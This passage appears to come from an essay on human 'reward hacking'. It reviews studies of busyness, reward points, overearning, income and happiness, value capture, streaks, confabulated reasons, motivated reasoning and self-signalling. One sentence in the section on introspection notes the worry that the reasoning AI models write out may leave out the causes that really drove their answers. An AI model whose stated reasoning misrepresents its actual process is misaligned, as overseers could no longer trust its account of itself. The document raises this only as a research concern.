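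Hsee and colleagues gave people an excuse to be active and didn't ask them about conflicting goals, so this failure doesn't refute their findings. But it is a reason to be less confident that small experiments on how people justify their time will hold up, as is Hyndman and Bisin's failure to reproduce the benefits of evenly spaced deadlines. PubMed, a large index of medical and psychological research, lists no obvious direct replication of the chocolate walk, though one may exist in a journal it doesn't cover. The mere urgency effect doesn't seem to have a well-known independent replication either. The large difference between 32 and 59 percent in the chocolate walk is encouraging, but larger studies may well find smaller effects.

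### When busyness is a reward hack

Busyness usually meets the first condition for a hack, because finishing tasks and feeling occupied normally go with making progress. Most cases therefore depend on whether the activity serves the need anyway and whether the person would rather have done something else.

The students who walked for chocolate weren't reward hacking. They needed a tolerable way to spend 15 minutes, and the walk provided one. A retired accountant who fills her week with choir practice and an allotment isn't reward hacking either if she enjoys them, even if the allotment costs more than the vegetables are worth. The same is true of someone who works 60 hours a week to pay the rent. The hours may be bad for him, but he needs a home and may have no better option.

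The people who took three chocolates because the offer was about to expire come closer to reward hacking. Responding to deadlines usually helps people avoid missing things that matter, but here it earned them two fewer chocolates. If they wanted the extra chocolates and would choose differently after thinking about it, they meet all three conditions, though the loss was small. Zhu, Yang and Hsee found that people chose better when they paid attention to the payoffs, which suggests that many would choose differently.

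A more serious case is a manager who answers forty emails a day and never starts the plan she calls the most important part of her job. Each reply gives her a small sense of progress. If she values keeping her clients happy above all and the replies do that, she is doing her job and has only misdescribed it. But if she ends every month wishing she had ignored half the emails and written the plan, she is hacking a reward. None of these studies followed people long enough to count how many are in her position.

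Sometimes people need distraction. A man whose wife has died may join three committees so that he doesn't have to sit at home in the evening. The committees won't resolve his grief, but they may make the first year bearable, and he may be glad of them later. If he is still joining committees after ten years and wishes he had let himself mourn, they have given him relief without helping him through his grief.

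Pretending to be busy for a boss is a different case. An employee who keeps a spreadsheet open because her manager judges people by how busy they look may know she is achieving nothing. She is gaming her manager's proxy, and if this lets her keep a job she needs, it serves her own purposes.

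## Money, points and scores

People who keep busy often collect something countable, such as wages, loyalty points or a score on a screen. The count usually tracks something they need, but it can keep rising after further increases have stopped helping them.

Money and loyalty points are each a *medium*, a token worth having only for what it will buy. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) argues that putting a medium between people's effort and its outcome can change which outcome they choose, even when the medium changes nothing else.

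### Points between work and ice cream

AcaWiki's summary of *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students chose between a six-minute task that earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a gallon of pistachio. Vanilla is generally more popular, so for most people the shorter task also had the better reward. About three-quarters of the students chose it.

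A second group had the same choice with points added. The six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio, so each task still led to the same ice cream. But now more than half of the students chose the longer task and got pistachio.

The points make the longer task look better. It earns about 14 points a minute, compared with 10 for the shorter one, and the extra minute alone earns 40 points. But the points have no value in themselves, so these differences don't matter. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Love Reward Points* quotes the researchers as writing that people "often fail to fully skip the medium".

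Another experiment in the paper makes it less likely that students chose as they did because they assumed an ice cream that required more points was better, as more expensive things often are. As Hsieh (2013) describes it in *Means versus Ends*, people could earn 60 points for a 20-minute survey or 100 points for a 25-minute one. Sixty points bought a pound of Snickers bars, while 100 points bought either Snickers or Almond Joy, which people generally liked less. Anyone who took the longer survey and then chose Snickers had worked an extra five minutes for nothing. According to AcaWiki, the paper's other experiments found similar effects to the first.

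According to Hsee, Yu and colleagues, a medium can also make an uncertain outcome look certain and hide diminishing returns. Someone who earns 10 points towards a prize draw has definitely gained the points but may never win anything. If each survey earns 10 points, and 10 points buy 8 songs, 20 buy 12 and 30 buy 14, the third survey adds only two songs but as many points as the first.

Later tests suggest that points don't always have this effect. Hsieh asked 69 people to imagine choosing between two bank branches. One was five minutes away and paid a $100 bonus immediately, while the other was six minutes away and paid $150 in three years. Hsieh also told some people that the bonuses came as 100 or 150 points. Among people who had just read that markets can change, adding points raised the share who chose the $150 from 16 to 53 percent. Among people who had read that markets are fixed,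 the share was 50 percent without points and 42 percent with them.

Hsieh's explanation is that people who believe in change pay more attention to the process of earning a reward than to the reward itself. But each group averaged fewer than 20 people, and the choice was not clearly a mistake. Turning $100 into $150 in three years is a return of over 14 percent a year, so the points may have pushed some people towards the better deal.

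Airline miles are a more familiar case. Pacific Standard describes a Delta scheme in which ordinary members earned five miles per dollar spent and needed at least 10,000 miles for a free trip. A traveller had to spend about $2,000 on tickets to get a flight worth roughly $120, a return of 6 percent. At that rate, someone who paid $60 extra for a ticket to earn more miles would get back $3.60. A traveller who would have bought the same tickets anyway got the 6 percent at no extra cost.

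### Chocolates nobody ate

Money is harder to study than points because people can save it and often don't know how much they will need. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by having people earn rewards they couldn't keep.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the set-up. Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. They could press a button to interrupt the music with a short noise like someone sawing wood. "High earners" earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and "low earners" for every 120. The researchers told participants at the start that they could eat the chocolates they had earned afterwards but couldn't take any away.

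High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. Before the task, they were forecast to eat about 3.75, so the surplus was foreseeable. *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, a blog post by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, indicates that the participants made these forecasts themselves. In other accounts, a separate group made them. If the participants did make the forecasts, they knowingly earned far more than they expected to eat.

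Hsee, Zhang and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", which means working until one feels tired instead of until one has enough. The averages only partly fit this explanation. If people had stopped only when they were tired, high and low earners should have listened to about the same number of noises, but high earners listened to about 214 and low earners to about 300. High earners still listened to far more than the 86 noises they needed to earn everything they ate.

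In another experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, some participants received a message after earning 12 chocolates that they had reached the limit. They could still press the button, but they listened to fewer noises and more music than people without a cap, and they rated themselves happier. This makes it less likely that people had kept pressing because they enjoyed it or disliked being idle.

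The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from an experiment with jokes. Participants earned jokes and then had to see all of them within three minutes, so each extra joke left less time to read the others. The best number was about 6.6, which allowed 27 seconds for each. People who started work immediately earned 11.3 on average, which left 16 seconds for each. People who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end. This nearly meets all three conditions for reward hacking: more jokes normally mean more fun, the extra ones reduced it, and people chose differently after a moment's reflection.

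Pressing a button for a few minutes is weak evidence of how people behave over a career. A worker who saves more than she can spend this year may need the money when she is ill or old, or may want to leave it to her children. She may also enjoy her job. Aubrey Daniels International criticises the study as narrow and its conclusions as too broad. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that removing people's usual reasons for earning was an advantage, because any overearning that remained must be real, but he agreed that the results might not apply directly to ordinary life. The participants may also have kept earning out of a habit that is sensible outside the experiment, where unspent earnings rarely vanish after a few minutes.

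*Mind over money* (2026) adds three studies that use a similar method. People reminded of money overearned more, and an eight-minute guided meditation weakened the effect. Psychologists have often failed to replicate earlier findings that reminders of money change behaviour, so this result needs an independent test.

### Whether more money makes people happier

If people routinely earned more than was useful to them, happiness might stop rising above some level of income. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at various moments, found that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000 a year. Many people had thought for years that it levelled off. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported from more than 450,000 survey responses that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only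 up to about $75,000.

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that happiness levels off at an income of about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. It keeps rising for most others, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton's survey had missed this because its yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

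Even the levelling off among unhappy people is now in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, notes that the joint paper took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data, there was no strong evidence that it flattened. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* also found little support for a plateau in other data. It used algorithms that could fit a curve of any shape, and they showed a similar steady rise.

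Killingsworth (2024), in *The Price of Happiness*, found that average happiness rose almost linearly with the logarithm of income, from $10,000 a year to over $500,000. This means going from $50,000 to $100,000 comes with about the same gain in happiness as going from $100,000 to $200,000, so each extra dollar comes with a smaller gain as people get richer.

The gains are also small. In the joint paper, the typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher, out of 100, than the typical person with $15,000. Income doubles about four times between those two levels, so each doubling comes with a little over one point, and a 10 percent raise comes with about 0.2 points. Many people with modest incomes are happier than many rich people.

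These figures also don't show how much happier a particular person would become by earning more. Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions* that the joint paper draws conclusions about the effect of income from comparisons between different people. Cheerful, healthy people may find it easier to earn a lot. The same problem affects *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024), which found that wealthy people were substantially happier than people with high incomes.

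Lotteries provide better evidence because chance decides who wins. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they won prizes of different sizes. Large prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, but had much smaller effects on happiness and mental health. In an American trial published in 2024, low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains soon faded.

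Money therefore often serves people's needs, even at incomes far above what they need to live on. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, Killingsworth argues that the continued rise in happiness with income counts against the worry that people aren't chasing what makes them happy. It does count against the strongest version of that worry, but the surveys compare people at different incomes without subtracting what they gave up to earn the money. If someone gets a 10 percent raise by working every Saturday, losing those Saturdays could easily lower their happiness by more than 0.2 points.

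We should say that people hack money as a reward only when they never use what they earn and don't need it as security. Suppose a seventy-year-old consultant has enough for any old age he can imagine and has provided for his children. He keeps accepting contracts he dislikes because he likes to see the total grow, and he wishes he had spent the time with his wife. He meets all three conditions. We don't know how many people are like him, because neither the chocolate experiments nor the income surveys measured this.

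### Scores that buy nothing

People are drawn to some numbers that buy them nothing. *Hedonomics* (Tu and Hsee, 2018) describes research in which video game players were happier and keener to continue when their score rose faster and faster, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, than when it rose by the same amount each time. This happened even when the score was meaningless and earned them no reward.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what can happen when people care about such numbers for a long time. His account has three parts:

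1. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or that are still taking shape.
2. An institution or a piece of technology presents the person with a simplified version of those values, usually a number.
3. The simplified version takes over in the person's own thinking about what to do.

For example, a student goes to university because she is curious about history. At first she treats her grades as a rough guide to how well she is learning. After two years, she chooses courses for the grades she expects and feels that a term went well if her average rose.

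The first two steps are easy to accept. Few people can say exactly what they want from learning or friendship, and institutions have good reasons to simplify. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that numbers are easy to pass between people because they leave out context. A teacher's written comments on a student's essay are informative to someone who knows the course, but an admissions office can't compare ten thousand sets of comments.

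The third step is harder to establish because an observer can't identify value capture from a student's course choices alone. A student who chases grades only because she needs a scholarship still values learning, and she may go back to choosing interesting courses once she has the money. Value capture requires that grades replace that value. Some of the best evidence comes from sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who interviewed people at American law schools about a magazine's rankings. They found that many applicants treated small differences in rank as real differences in quality and gave less thought to which school would suit them.

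Nguyen also needs to explain why capture is bad, since someone's values can change for the better. He argues that institutions design their measures to work for everyone, so the measures are unlikely to fit any particular person well. Someone who adopts them also stops adjusting their values in response to experience. The student with the rising average may be bored by her courses, but she no longer treats boredom as a sign that something is wrong.

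Complete value capture doesn't meet the third condition of the definition of reward hacking used for sugar and status. Like the addict who endorses the addiction, the student who now cares only about her average wouldn't, on reflection, prefer to have learned more. Nguyen can still say that she has lost something, because he objects partly to how she came by her values. Capture is probably often incomplete, though, and a person who remembers why they started can still notice what the number doesn't measure.

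### Games and institutions

Nguyen develops the account in *The Score* (2026), a book about why people enjoy scores in games but often find them oppressive at work and school. In a game, players adopt a goal for an hour because pursuing it is enjoyable. A climber may try hard to reach the top of a boulder that has an easy path up the back, because she wants the climb. When the game is over, she can forget the goal, and if she doesn't like the game, she can play another.

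Scores in institutions are harder to stop using. A lecturer can't easily swap citation counts for a measure that suits her better, because her employer and every other university use them. Nguyen gives himself as an example of capture. He went into philosophy because he loved its questions, then spent years writing for highly ranked journals on topics that bored him.

The distinction is useful but not sharp. Some people keep playing a game long after they have stopped enjoying it, because they don't want to lose their rank, and some salespeople treat a monthly target as a game and forget it at the weekend. The main difference is whether a person can put the score aside when it stops serving its purpose.

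One reply to Nguyen is that simple measures help people act. Someone who only wants to "be healthier" may do nothing for years, but with a target of 8,000 steps a day they can check each evening whether they need to walk more. In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016), Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 experiments and found that prompting people to monitor their progress improved goal attainment by about 0.4 standard deviations. A 2022 review led by Ty Ferguson found that people given activity trackers walked about 1,800 more steps a day.

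Simple measures also help people work together. Nurses on a ward may care about patients in slightly different ways, but they can agree to reduce the number of infections and check whether they have done it. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need such measures, but he objects to people adopting them as their whole view of what matters. Neth's formal reply argues that following a proxy leaves people worse off only under certain conditions, which also supports using a number while it helps.

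### Counting steps and pages

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin tested what happens when people measure things they do for fun. In six experiments, people coloured in shapes, walked or read, and some of them could see how much they had done. Measurement tended to make them do more but enjoy it less. It could also make them less inclined to continue and less happy overall.

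Etkin argues that counting draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. Nobody paid the participants for extra steps or pages, so counting alone seems to have had this effect. Someone who reads for pleasure may get through 60 pages instead of 40 when she counts them, but enjoy the reading less.

These results don't contradict the benefits of activity trackers. Extra steps help someone who walks to lower their blood pressure, even if the walk is a little duller, but may not help someone who walks to enjoy the woods. The experiments were short, though, and a walker who dislikes the count can stop looking at it.

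### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. Suppose a hotel chain's strategy is to please its guests, and it tracks this with a survey. A manager who surrogates starts to think the survey score *is* the strategy. He may ask guests at checkout for full marks and sincerely believe he is carrying out the strategy.

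Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation in experiments where people acted as managers. *Lost in Translation* (2012) found that people surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the strategy than when it depended on one. With several measures, a manager may find it easier to remember that none of them is the whole strategy. The three researchers found in a 2013 paper that people also surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy.

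The American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting relationships with its customers and set staff targets for the number of accounts each customer held. Staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Harris and Tayler, writing in *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, present this well-known case as surrogation. But many of the staff feared losing their jobs, and someone who secretly opens an account for a stranger is unlikely to think this builds a relationship. Those employees were knowingly gaming a target. Surrogation better describes managers who saw the account numbers and believed that customers were becoming more loyal.

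### Broken streaks

Many apps track how many days in a row a person has done something, such as practising a language or meditating. In *On or Off Track* (2023), Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch report seven studies of these *streaks*. People were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one. The difference depended on how the log displayed their behaviour, so two people who had done the same things could make different choices.

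Silverman and Barasch explain that people come to see keeping a streak going as a goal in itself. A broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves than when the cause was outside their control. It discouraged them less when they could repair it, for example by doing an extra task.

A 90-day streak can get someone to practise Spanish on an evening when they are tired and would otherwise skip it. But the same person may start doing the easiest lesson available just before midnight, which extends the streak but teaches them nothing. If they wanted to learn Spanish and are annoyed a year later that they can't hold a conversation, they have hacked the reward. Giving up when a missed day resets the count is also a mistake, because the learner still knows almost all the Spanish they knew the day before.

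## How people explain these pursuits to themselves

Someone who does the easiest Spanish lesson just before midnight will probably say, if a friend asks, that they are keeping up their Spanish. People may arrive at explanations like this in three steps. First, they don't know exactly why they did something, so they supply a likely reason. Second, they tend to believe a flattering reason over other likely ones. Third, once they have a good reason, they feel free to do more of the same. Most experiments test only one of these steps, so the full sequence is pieced together from separate findings, and the evidence is weakest for the third.

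### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers asked about it directly.

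Nisbett and Wilson argue that people can't directly observe the mental process that produces a choice. When people are asked for a reason, they name a cause that seems likely, much as a stranger guessing about them would. Their explanation is therefore right only when the real cause is obvious.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". Pairs like this raised the chance that students would later give a related word, such as Tide when asked for a detergent, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall most of the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known detergent or their mothers used it. Those reasons may well have been true, but they don't account for the increase. A sincere and sensible explanation can leave out a cause that mattered, which is also a worry about the reasoning that AI models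 write out.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they picked badly, because they were no better than the participants at predicting what would influence people. The effect of position surprised them, since they had been trying to sway people with the smell of the garments. The question about stockings also had no correct answer, which pushed people into inventing one.

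The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper who looked along the row and liked the last pair best could report that accurately without knowing that the order had made it look better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change a habit. A woman who wonders why she keeps buying biscuits may know only that they looked good, but she needs to know about the display beside the till.

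### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

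Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. The figure was no higher than 26 percent even when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In most of the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made with as much detail and confidence as they explained real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the test on computers in Singapore, and people noticed 16.9 percent of the swaps at the time.

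People might also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped eight colour photographs for each of 41 people, then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the wrong pictures. Participants had mentioned 56 percent of the swaps, and they correctly identified 83 percent of the rest. Of the ten people who had mentioned none, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons anyway. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents appeared to notice about 10 percent of swaps at the time, but afterwards said they had noticed more than half.

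The original finding may partly hold up, because the experiment used faces. When Grassi and colleagues switched to black-and-white faces, 23 new participants could identify only 29 percent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils still widened at these swaps. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants had noticed, but pupils may react to something a person isn't aware of. In the 2005 experiment, some people were probably fooled and others were probably being polite. Both groups could produce, within seconds and without practice, a convincing reason for something they had never chosen.

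### What people do know about their choices

Other evidence suggests that people understand many of their choices quite well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared their answers with weights that a computer model had estimated from their choices.

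A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of weights had exactly the same pattern. The average was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choices between homes, and 0.57 when people chose between films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Other people who had seen all of a participant's choices described that participant's method less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their method from their own choices.

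The two lines of research are more compatible than they seem, because Morris and colleagues listed every attribute on the screen, so participants could see the real influences, whereas Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that nobody was thinking about. A man choosing between two jobs can probably say whether pay mattered more to him than the commute. He may be much less able to say whether he cares so much about pay because his brother earns more.

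### Reaching the conclusion one wants

*Motivated reasoning*, or reasoning steered by the conclusion a person would like to reach, could explain why people give flattering reasons for what they do. Ignorance alone would make their reasons wrong, but not especially flattering. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that what people want to believe affects which facts and rules come to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers more of her successes than her failures. She may also work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Each step seems reasonable to her, and she doesn't realise that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted to believe something else.

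Kunda also argues that people can't believe something just because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. A woman who eats half a packet of biscuits every evening will find it hard to believe that biscuits are good for her. She can more easily believe that she has had an unusually hard week, because there is usually some evidence for that.

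In one of Kunda's own experiments, from 1987, students read an article which said that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while for men, who weren't at risk, consumption made no such difference. The women's doubts seem to have come partly from not wanting the article to be true, because any good reasons they had to doubt it, such as years of drinking coffee without trouble, would also have applied to men who drank a lot of coffee.

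Critics have long argued that many findings of this type can be explained without wishful thinking, since people with different experiences should respond differently to the same evidence. Kunda wrote partly in reply to them. The dispute continues, and *Thirty years since Kunda*, by Saucier, Walter and Demetriades, reviews 143 communication studies with it in mind. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), the economist Alexander Coutts found that people revised their beliefs in much the same uneven way whether or not the news mattered to them. An uneven response to evidence is therefore not enough to show wishful thinking.

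Motivated reasoning is a problem for any definition of reward hacking that relies on what people want on reflection, because people can rationalise while they reflect. Kunda's review suggests a partial remedy, which is that people who expect to justify a judgement to others think harder and make fewer of several common errors. This works only if they know they will have to justify it before they see the evidence, and it doesn't help people who have no better way of thinking about the question. For example, a man might say on Sunday how he wants to spend his evenings, knowing that his wife will ask him on Friday how they went. His answer is probably better evidence of what he wants on reflection than what he says on Thursday night while watching television.

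### Arms in cold water

People also do things to get favourable evidence about what kind of person they are, which is called *self-signalling*. The classic demonstration is in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, by Quattrone and Tversky (1984). They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. The students then heard that people are born with one of two types of heart, one of which is linked to a shorter life. Half heard that this type increases tolerance of cold after exercise, and half heard that it reduces it. Everyone then exercised for about a minute and repeated the test.

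Most students changed how long they kept their arm in the water, in whichever direction indicated a healthy heart. Tversky told the Stanford University News Service that it isn't rational to think good examination results can themselves affect anyone's health. In an anonymous questionnaire, only nine of the 38 students admitted trying to change their result. Two of those nine concluded that they had the healthy type of heart, compared with 20 of the 29 who denied trying. The good news seems to have been more convincing to people who didn't realise they had arranged it, though these groups are small.

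Later experiments support the main result. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they would tolerate when their tolerance supposedly predicted the future quality of their skin, yet their reports of how hard they had tried implied the opposite. In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), researchers told people that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence, then had them track dots on a screen as quickly as they could. People deceived themselves when the researchers described their performance in vague terms, but not when the researchers gave exact figures.

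If that result applies outside the laboratory, an exact count can help people be honest with themselves, though counts cause other problems. Five empty bottles in the recycling, for example, make it harder to believe that one drinks little during the week.

### Refusing a slice of cake

Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, turned this idea into a model, starting from a puzzle about dieting. One slice of cake has no noticeable effect on a dieter's weight, yet refusing it can feel like a victory and eating it like a defeat. They suggest that people get *diagnostic utility* from their choices, the pleasure or pain of learning something about themselves.

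Let *x* be what a person chooses and *θ* a trait they are unsure about, such as self-discipline. The person's total utility is

*u*(*x*, *θ*) + *λ* Σ *V*(*θ*) [*f*(*θ* | *x*) − *f*(*θ*)].

The first part is the ordinary value of the outcome. In the second part, *V*(*θ*) is how good it would feel to know for certain that one had trait *θ*. The person thinks they have the trait with probability *f*(*θ*) before the choice and *f*(*θ* | *x*) after it. The sum runs over all possible traits, and *λ* is how much the person cares about what the choice reveals about them. The model assumes that people can't observe the trait directly but that it affects their choices, so they learn about it from what they do.

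For example, a woman might think she is equally likely to be disciplined or lax. Knowing she was disciplined would be worth 10 units to her, knowing she was lax would be worth 0, and *λ* is 0.4. She is offered cake. After subtracting the harm to her health, eating it is worth 2 units if she is disciplined and 6 if she is lax, because a lax person feels more tempted. If a disciplined person would refuse the cake and a lax person would eat it, refusing raises the probability that she is disciplined from 0.5 to 1, which is worth 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2 units. Eating lowers the probability to 0, a loss of 2 units.

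| | Total if she eats the cake | Total if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **If she is disciplined** | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **If she is lax** | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

A person offered cake refuses it if she is disciplined and eats it if she is lax, so she is right to treat her choice as evidence of how disciplined she is. If she didn't care what the choice showed about her, she would eat the cake either way. Self-signalling has therefore helped her control herself.

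If she cares much more about her self-image, with *λ* at 1.5, the bad news from eating the cake takes away 7.5 units. She now refuses even if she is lax, because eating would leave her with 6 − 7.5, or −1.5. But since she would refuse whatever she was like, refusing is no longer evidence of her character and can't improve her opinion of herself. She goes without cake only to keep that opinion from getting worse.

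The model assumes that people discount their own good acts when they might have done them just to feel good about themselves. In Prelec and Bodner's example, donating 25 cents isn't evidence of generosity if a selfish person would also donate it to feel generous. They concede that people may not actually reason this way, and the students who believed their own cold-water results didn't.

If people do take their actions at face value, self-signalling can become a form of reward hacking. People normally feel disciplined or generous because they act that way. Someone who buys running shoes and a training diary may get some of that feeling from the purchase alone. If they then don't run, and wish they had, they have gained the feeling without the fitness. This follows from self-signalling, but the cold-water experiments didn't test it.

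### When a flattering belief helps

A flattering belief about oneself can sometimes help. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole show that overconfidence can make up for present bias.

Suppose working on a job application takes a man 4 units of effort today and will bring him 10 units of benefit later if it succeeds. The true chance of success is 0.6, so on average he would gain 6 for an effort of 4. But he gives later benefits only half their proper weight, so he compares 3 with 4 and puts the application off. If he believes his chance is 0.9, he compares 4.5 with 4 and works on it today.

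The same mistake hurts him if his true chance is only 0.3. The application is worth 3 units on average, less than the 4 units of effort it takes, but he still applies because he believes his chance is 0.9. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Bénabou and Tirole discuss the pleasure and motivation people get from such beliefs, and the poor decisions they make when they ignore warnings. The usefulness of a flattering belief depends on whether the pursuit it supports is good for the person.

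People get plenty of feedback that should correct such beliefs, but they may forget it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), the economist Florian Zimmermann gave people an intelligence test and told them how they had done compared with three randomly chosen members of their group. Good and bad feedback both changed people's opinions of their performance straight away. A month later, good feedback still had an effect, but the effect of bad feedback had largely faded. People also remembered bad feedback less well. The bias shrank when Zimmermann offered more money for accuracy, so people could probably still recall some of the bad feedback when they had a reason to try.

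In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets studied store managers who repeatedly competed for bonuses and learned how they ranked each time. The managers overestimated how well they would do and remembered their past results as better than they were. Those with rosier memories also tended to make more overconfident predictions. The researchers couldn't assign memories at random, so something else about these managers might explain both. But the study shows that overconfidence can persist despite years of clear feedback on performance that affects pay.

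### A good enough excuse

People may also do more of something when they have a flattering reason for it. The students who walked further for the same quantity of chocolate needed only a weak reason, and a weak reason may also be enough to get people to spend. In *The Functional Alibi* (2016), Anat Keinan, Ran Kivetz and Oded Netzer argue that a small practical feature can make a luxury easier to buy, because it gives the buyer a justification besides pleasure.

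Researchers analysed more than 1,000 online handbag reviews and ran field and laboratory studies. They found that people exaggerated the value of a practical feature, and how often they would use it, when it was part of a luxury product. The effect was stronger for expensive, frivolous purchases that made people feel guilty, and weaker when they were buying a present. Someone who buys a very expensive bag "because it fits a laptop" may sincerely believe that is the reason. If she loves the bag and can afford it, the excuse only spares her some pointless guilt, and she isn't hacking a reward. The excuse does more harm when a buyer is in debt and has promised herself to stop buying expensive bags.

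Many people justify indulgence by saying that they have earned it. In *License to Sin* (2012), Jessie de Witt Huberts, Catharine Evers and Denise de Ridder had women work on a task for the same length of time, but led some of them to think they had done more work than others. Those women then ate more snacks in what was presented as a taste test. Since all the women had done the same work, tiredness can't easily explain the difference. The three researchers' 2014 review, *"Because I Am Worth It"*, argues that people often give in to temptation by finding reasons to do so, not only by losing control.

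This claim resembles *moral licensing*, the idea that doing something good makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Bénabou and Henkel discuss it, along with other forms of self-signalling and self-deception, in a review of research on identity. The idea is popular but has a poor record in replications. In an experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to replicate this work three times, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and failed each time.

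A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues found an average licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations across 91 studies. But researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to about zero. A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found that licensing was stronger when other people were watching. If that is right, people may rely more on a good reputation than on a private sense of having earned something.

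Eating snacks after hard work is a different behaviour from giving less to charity after praising oneself, so these failures don't refute the work on deserved indulgence. But that work also relies on small laboratory studies, and it needs large replications before anyone can say how much "I've earned this" adds to what people eat.

### Choosing not to look

People can protect an explanation by avoiding facts that would undermine it. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (2016), Linda Thunström and colleagues offered people restaurant-style meals and free information about the calories in them. About 58 percent chose not to see the information. Among people at risk from overeating, those who avoided it consumed significantly more calories. Some participants may not have found a calorie count useful, but that explains less well why the at-risk people who avoided it ate more.

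*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, describes the same behaviour when somebody else bears the cost. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, they knew a stranger would get $1 if they took $6 and $5 if they took $5, and 74 percent took the $5. In another version, the stranger's payments might be swapped, which would make $6 the better choice for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent didn't. When the payments in this version weren't swapped, only about four in ten took the $5.

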